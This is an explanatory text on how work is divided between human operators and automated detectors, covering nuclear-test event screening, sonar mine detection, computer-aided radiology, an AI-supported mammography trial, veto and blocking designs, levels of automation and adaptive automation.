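In most of the experiments on pairs, the person and the machine both judged every case and the person made the final decision. Designers can instead let the machine discard cases before anybody sees them, for example, or let it act unless somebody objects.

| Arrangement | What the operator examines | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine filters, person decides | Only the cases that the machine passes on | Nobody sees a signal that the machine discarded |
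| Both look, machine advises | Every case, with the machine's opinion | The operator overlooks what the machine did not mark |
| Machine sorts cases by risk, people divide their effort accordingly | Every case, but some more thoroughly | A signal rated as low-risk gets only a brief look |
| Machine acts, person may veto | As many cases as time allows | A wrong action goes ahead because nobody objected in time |
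| Person acts, machine blocks unsafe actions | The whole task | The machine blocks an action that was safe |

In 2002 Allen and Kessel proposed choosing among such arrangements on the principle that a detector's responsibility must match its ability. They used this principle to explain why sonar and mine-hunting operators had switched off their detection aids.

An example shows how a mismatch could lead to that. Suppose an operator takes 100 minutes to search 100 sonar beams, and an aid marks 30 of them. If the aid misses so few targets that the operator can skip the other 70 beams, the search takes 30 minutes, which saves 70. If the aid isn't that good, the operator still has to search all 100 beams and also deal with the marks. At a minute per mark, the search then takes 130 minutes, 30 more than without the aid.

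An aid that slows operators down might be worth having if it finds targets they would miss. But operators on watch can't count the targets they would have missed without it, while every false mark is obvious to them. A designer can correct this by building a better detector or by giving the existing one a smaller job, such as accounting for the noise of friendly ships.

### Filtering the world's earthquakes

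The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its International Data Centre in Vienna looks for them using stations around the world that record ground motion, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air. Software links detections at different stations into events, and analysts decide which events are real. Most real events are natural, mainly earthquakes.

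The software issues its first list of events about an hour and a half after the recordings and its third after six hours, according to Graham and Le Bras in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. Analysts work through the third list, correcting wave arrival times, relabelling waves that the software misidentified and adding ones it missed. Then they search for events not on the list, and a further review checks the quality of the result. Between 2000 and 2020 the analysts accepted 818,394 events, of which 666,465 met the stricter standard for the official bulletin.

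Graham and Le Bras report that analysts rejected around 43% of the events on the software's third list and added around 20% that it had missed. For every 1,000 events on the software's list, analysts therefore kept about 570 and added about 140 to 200, depending on whether the 20% is a share of the finished list or of the software's list. Judged by the analysts' decisions, the software missed 20% to 26% of real events. Analysts also changed the arrival times of 47% of the waves in the official bulletin. They therefore do much of the detection themselves, as well as checking the software's.

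These figures are calculated as if the analysts were always right. *International Data Centre* (2012) compared their official bulletin with one made by matching new recordings against those of earlier events, and found additional candidates, mostly small ones. The official bulletin does include all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced, but that is little evidence of how well the system would detect a small secret test.

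The weakness of this arrangement is that there can be more cases than people can review. The centre's criteria for what counts as an event are meant to keep the third list short enough for its analysts to process, according to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026). After the magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake of 26 December 2004, the software proposed so many events that interactive review became impossible. Staffing therefore partly determines how small an event the centre looks for. The smallest events also take the most time to check. *International Data Centre* estimates that they and the search for enough supporting stations take up at least half of the analysts' working time.

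### What the silent stations reveal

Many of the rejected events arise because the software builds an event from the stations that detected something and ignores those that did not. It can therefore combine unrelated vibrations from distant places into one earthquake that never happened. An analyst also considers which other stations should have detected the earthquake if it were real.

Suppose three stations recorded nothing at the time of a suspected event. Given its size and place, a real event would have had a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of registering at them. If those chances are independent, all three stations would miss a real event only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of the time, so the lack of detections is strong evidence that the event isn't real.

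In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) built this reasoning into a classifier that could screen events before the analysts see them. They used 587,407 events from the software's first list, which is less reliable than its third, and experts had confirmed only 41.6% of these events. The classifier compares each event with a physical model of how waves travel, including which stations should have detected it. Cohen and colleagues measured how many false events it could remove while keeping 95% of the real ones.

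The table converts their results into events, assuming that 416 in every 1,000 are real. Each method loses about 21 of those.

| Screening method | False events removed | Events left to review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Simple features, such as magnitude, depth and number of stations | 176 | 803 |
| The same, plus agreement with the physical model | 346 | 633 |
| A more complex model that also uses each station's record | 419 | 560 |

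Most of the improvement from the physical model came from including which stations detected the event and which did not. When Cohen and colleagues added only the timing and strength of the recorded waves, the share of false events removed rose from 30% to 35%. Adding the detection pattern raised it to 59%.

Using the classifier as a filter would risk discarding real events. The test year contained 61,658 events, and a filter that lost 5% of the real ones would have removed roughly 1,300. The analysts' own search might recover some of them. It would be safer to use the classifier to rank the list, so that analysts review the likeliest events first and reach the doubtful ones if they have time.

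The treaty also limits what the classifier may use. An event's location helps to predict whether it is real, but Cohen and colleagues kept it out of the final decision rule because a country that knew the software was more likely to reject events from a particular region could test a weapon there.

### Mines seen in a fifth of a second

A filter can also speed up a visual search. In a study from the University of California, San Diego, described in R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* (2015), software searched 450 sonar images of the seabed, which contained 150 inert mines, and six people then examined what it had flagged. They saw small pieces of the images for a fifth of a second each. At that speed, 3,400 pieces take a little over 11 minutes. Electrodes on each viewer's scalp recorded brain activity, and a second program searched the recordings for the change that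 occurs when something catches a person's attention.

The image software works in stages, each of which aims to keep 99.5% of the mines and only 50% of the false detections. After ten stages, it would keep 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95% of the mines and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% of the false detections. A stage can therefore be poor at rejecting false detections as long as it almost never rejects a mine, which is the balance principle at a small scale. The calculation assumes that later stages do as well as earlier ones, but the false detections that remain are presumably harder to reject.

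All six viewers did better with the screened images than with the full set, and best with the most strictly screened version. Some, but apparently not all, also outperformed the software alone. The coverage, including Route Fifty's *The cyborg approach to spotting mines at sea*, gives no figures for these results. The viewers saw the full set first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment tests whether screening helps, but not whether reading brain signals works better than having viewers press a key.

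One image in three would contain a mine if each mine had its own image. But a real survey might cover miles of empty seabed, and viewers who rarely see a mine would probably miss more of them. They would also be unable to find a mine that the software had discarded.

### Boxes that draw the eye

When the machine only advises, the operator can still find what it missed. Software for reading X-rays has worked this way for decades, drawing circles or boxes around suspicious areas and leaving the radiologist to search the whole image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews experiments in which the marks made people worse at searching the unmarked areas.

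In a 1993 study, trainee radiologists looked briefly at chest X-rays with one region circled. The circle contained a tumour only half the time, so it was uninformative. The trainees nevertheless became better at recognising tumours inside the circle and worse at detecting those outside it. In an experiment published in 2004, participants missed twice as many targets when the wrong place was marked as when nothing was marked.

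Automated marks can help or harm radiologists, depending on how accurate the software is and when the marks appear. In a 2001 experiment, marks helped when the software found 90% of targets and made one false mark for every two images. With less accurate software, radiologists did worse than with none, mainly because they missed targets it had not marked. In a later study by the same group, marks that appeared with the image impaired performance, while those that appeared after the radiologist had interpreted it had little effect. Showing the marks later therefore avoids the harm, but it may also remove the benefit.

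Laboratory tests of this software were often favourable, but a large study of practising radiologists, published around 2015, found that it did not improve the accuracy of mammography on any measure. The study covered an older generation of the software.

Kneusel and Mozer propose replacing boxes with soft highlighting, which makes each part of an image stand out according to the software's confidence. They first tested it on people searching a grid of 100 handwritten digits for ten 2s. Even a weak simulated classifier, with a d′ of 0.75, seemed to help, as people took an average of 10.7 seconds to find eight of the targets with highlighting and 11.4 seconds without it. Kneusel and Mozer tried several ways of analysing these results and warn readers to be cautious about them. From seven experiments, including some with natural images and a real classifier, they conclude that soft highlighting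 helped more than boxes did. This is more encouraging than most of the evidence on graded alarms, perhaps because shading shows people where to look as well as how worried to be.

Another remedy is to have the operator and the software make their judgements independently. In a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the software's risk score exceeded a preset limit, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent but saves them no reading time.

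### Sorting mammograms by risk

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look at hundreds of mammograms a week, most of which show no cancer. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A Swedish trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to have their examinations read with or without AI. In the AI group, the software rated each examination as low, intermediate or high risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

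*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
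| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in detection is statistically significant (p = 0.031). A laxer criterion cannot explain it, because false alarms did not increase. The figures give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without.

The workload fell because most examinations had one reader instead of two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share at about 90%. With two readers for the rest, every 100 examinations need 90 + (10 × 2) = 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The trial's interim report gave a reduction of 44.3%.

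The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that it was better.

In the table, the AI group's 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women were 19.5% of all its cancers, so screening must have found about 6.4 per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 5.0 for the control group. Per 1,000 women, the AI group therefore had 1.4 more cancers detected at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, even though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with.

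Some of the extra 1.2 may be cancers that would have come to light after the trial's follow-up ended, and finding those early could be valuable. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. The detection rate rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Harmless growths are therefore less likely to explain most of the difference, but only longer follow-up could settle the question.

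Sorting alone can't explain the better detection. Suppose one reader finds 65% of cancers, two find 75%, and the software puts 90% of the cancers in the high-risk group. Detection would then be (0.9 × 75%) + (0.1 × 65%) = 74%. That would be an excellent result for 45% less work, but still slightly below double reading for everybody. The radiologists must also have read differently. The software may have pointed out cancers they would have overlooked. They may also have been more willing to report a cancer in the high-risk group, where cancers were more common. The trial introduced the sorting and the detection support together, so it can't separate these effects.

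The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, and had no group in which the software worked alone, so it does not show whether the combination achieved complementarity. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection was also higher with AI in the Danish programme (8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.0 without it) and the German programme (6.7 against 5.7). Those programmes did not assign women at random, so the Swedish result is stronger evidence.

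Readers are most likely to miss a cancer that the software rates as low-risk, because the examination gets one reader instead of two and that reader has reason to expect no cancer. A screening programme could monitor this by sending a random sample of low-risk examinations to a second reader and counting the cancers that the first reader missed.

### Vetoes and blocks

Unlike someone reading a mammogram, a missile-defence crew may have only seconds to decide, so designers sometimes let the machine act unless the operator objects. The Patriot system was working roughly this way when it fired on friendly forces.

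Suppose a machine must handle 1,000 tracks and wrongly classifies 20 as hostile. The operator has time to examine 300 and recognises every error among them. If the operator can't tell in advance which tracks are doubtful, they will catch about 6 of the 20 errors. If the machine acts unless the operator vetoes, it will act on the other 14. Requiring the operator's approval would prevent those 14 wrong actions, but it would also stop the machine from acting on any real threat among the 700 unexamined tracks. The choice between veto and approval determines what happens to tracks the operator has no time to examine, so it should depend on whether a wrong action is worse than a missed one.

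To use a veto, the operator also needs some evidence that the machine lacks. If the display shows only the machine's classification of the track, even an operator with plenty of time has little basis for objecting.

In the reverse arrangement, a person runs the task and the machine prevents certain actions. Fitts and colleagues favoured it for basic safety rules, and it suits any rule that a designer can state exactly and a sensor can check reliably. For example, many Airbus airliners limit how far the pilot can raise the nose, because pitching up too steeply can stall the aircraft.

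The machine has to be very good at telling safe actions from unsafe ones here, because unsafe actions are rare and the operator may have no way to overrule it. If one action in a million is unsafe and the machine wrongly intervenes in one safe action in 10,000, it will intervene wrongly about 100 times for each time it is right. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The protection was sound in principle, but the flight computers acted on these readings and twice pushed the nose down in level flight, injuring more than 100 people.

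### Ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in work on undersea robots. The best-known version is the slightly revised one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
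| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale makes some distinctions very clear, such as the one between approval (level 5) and veto (level 6). But it describes a single decision, and a system usually does more than decide. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave each of the four stages of a task its own level.

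They also proposed a way of choosing the levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes would be, and adjusts the level if necessary. They were more willing to recommend high automation for acquiring and analysing information than for making risky decisions. The advice is sensible, but a faulty analysis can lead an operator to the wrong decision even when the operator alone makes it.

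The levels don't fit some of the arrangements above well. A filter is at about level 4 for the cases it passes on, since it suggests that each one is a signal, but nearer level 10 for the cases it discards, because the operator never hears of them. Software that sorts mammograms has no obvious level, because it decides how much human attention each woman gets but doesn't settle her diagnosis. Describing either system by one number leaves out the feature most likely to cause harm.

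Drawing on their work on metro control centres, Wang, Guo and colleagues argue in *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* that the traditional levels of automation are hard to use directly when allocating supervisory work. They argue that designers should concentrate on how operators think together with the system and how they take over from it. A level number does not specify how much warning the operator gets before a takeover or what the display shows at that moment.

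Levels of automation also don't specify who is responsible for the result. Eric Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, examines cases in which automation has the authority to act but the pilot remains responsible. The pilot then has to monitor the automation, a task that is on neither's list. The report simulates an airliner's approach under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counts the monitoring that such mismatches create. Under Allen and Kessel's principle, a designer should ask whether responsibility matches ability for the person as well as for the machine. It doesn't when a pilot has to answer for a decision but has no time to check it.

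### Changing the division during the work

A fixed division of work suits a steady workload, but the number of contacts on a sonar watch can double in minutes. Most researchers on the subject favour dynamic allocation, also called adaptive allocation, which lets the division change with the workload. A hull-sonar operator can follow six contacts only briefly, so a designer might have the computer take over the least important tracks when the number of contacts reaches six and return them when it falls to three. The gap between the two thresholds prevents tracks from being passed back and forth whenever a single contact appears or disappears.

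*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments published since 2000 to test whether adaptive automation works. Effects are in Hedges' g, and positive values favour adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the task | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | +0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | +0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

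Trust in the automation also increased, by about 0.40, though this result varied more between studies. The safety result is based mostly on indirect measures, such as situation awareness and responses to simulated failures, because accidents seldom occur in laboratory studies.

These numbers are rougher than they look. Johnson gives all of them as approximations, and the three intervals have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured in different ways. The numbers also combine experiments that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and experiments that compared it with manual work. If an operator does better with adaptive automation than by hand, the benefit may come from having automation rather than from switching it on and off. A designer choosing between fixed and adaptive automation needs separate results from the first kind of experiment.

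The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the change. They were largest when the system responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, and somewhat smaller when it responded to events, such as an emergency. They were smallest and least consistent when it responded to falling performance. By then the operator is already in difficulty, and a takeover after a mistake can feel like a reprimand. In some experiments, this kind of switching increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

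Operators can also control the switching themselves, which researchers call adaptable automation. In experiments, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found that people under stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they could choose the level of automation. But deciding when to hand over a task adds to the operator's work, and an overloaded operator may not do it. One compromise is for the machine to offer help and wait for the operator's answer.

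Whatever the trigger, operators need to know who is doing what. If the computer takes over three tracks without notice, the operator may keep working on them, and if it later returns them without notice, they may go unwatched. Johnson recommends that the display show the current division of work and preferably the reason for the latest change.

Adaptive automation could also give operators regular practice and so reduce the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. None of the 35 experiments measured skill over the long term, though two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One of these found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline. An operator whose computer takes over whenever the work becomes difficult would mainly practise the easy parts. To preserve the skills needed in an emergency, the system would sometimes have to leave a demanding task with the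 operator, preferably in a simulator or when a mistake would do little harm.
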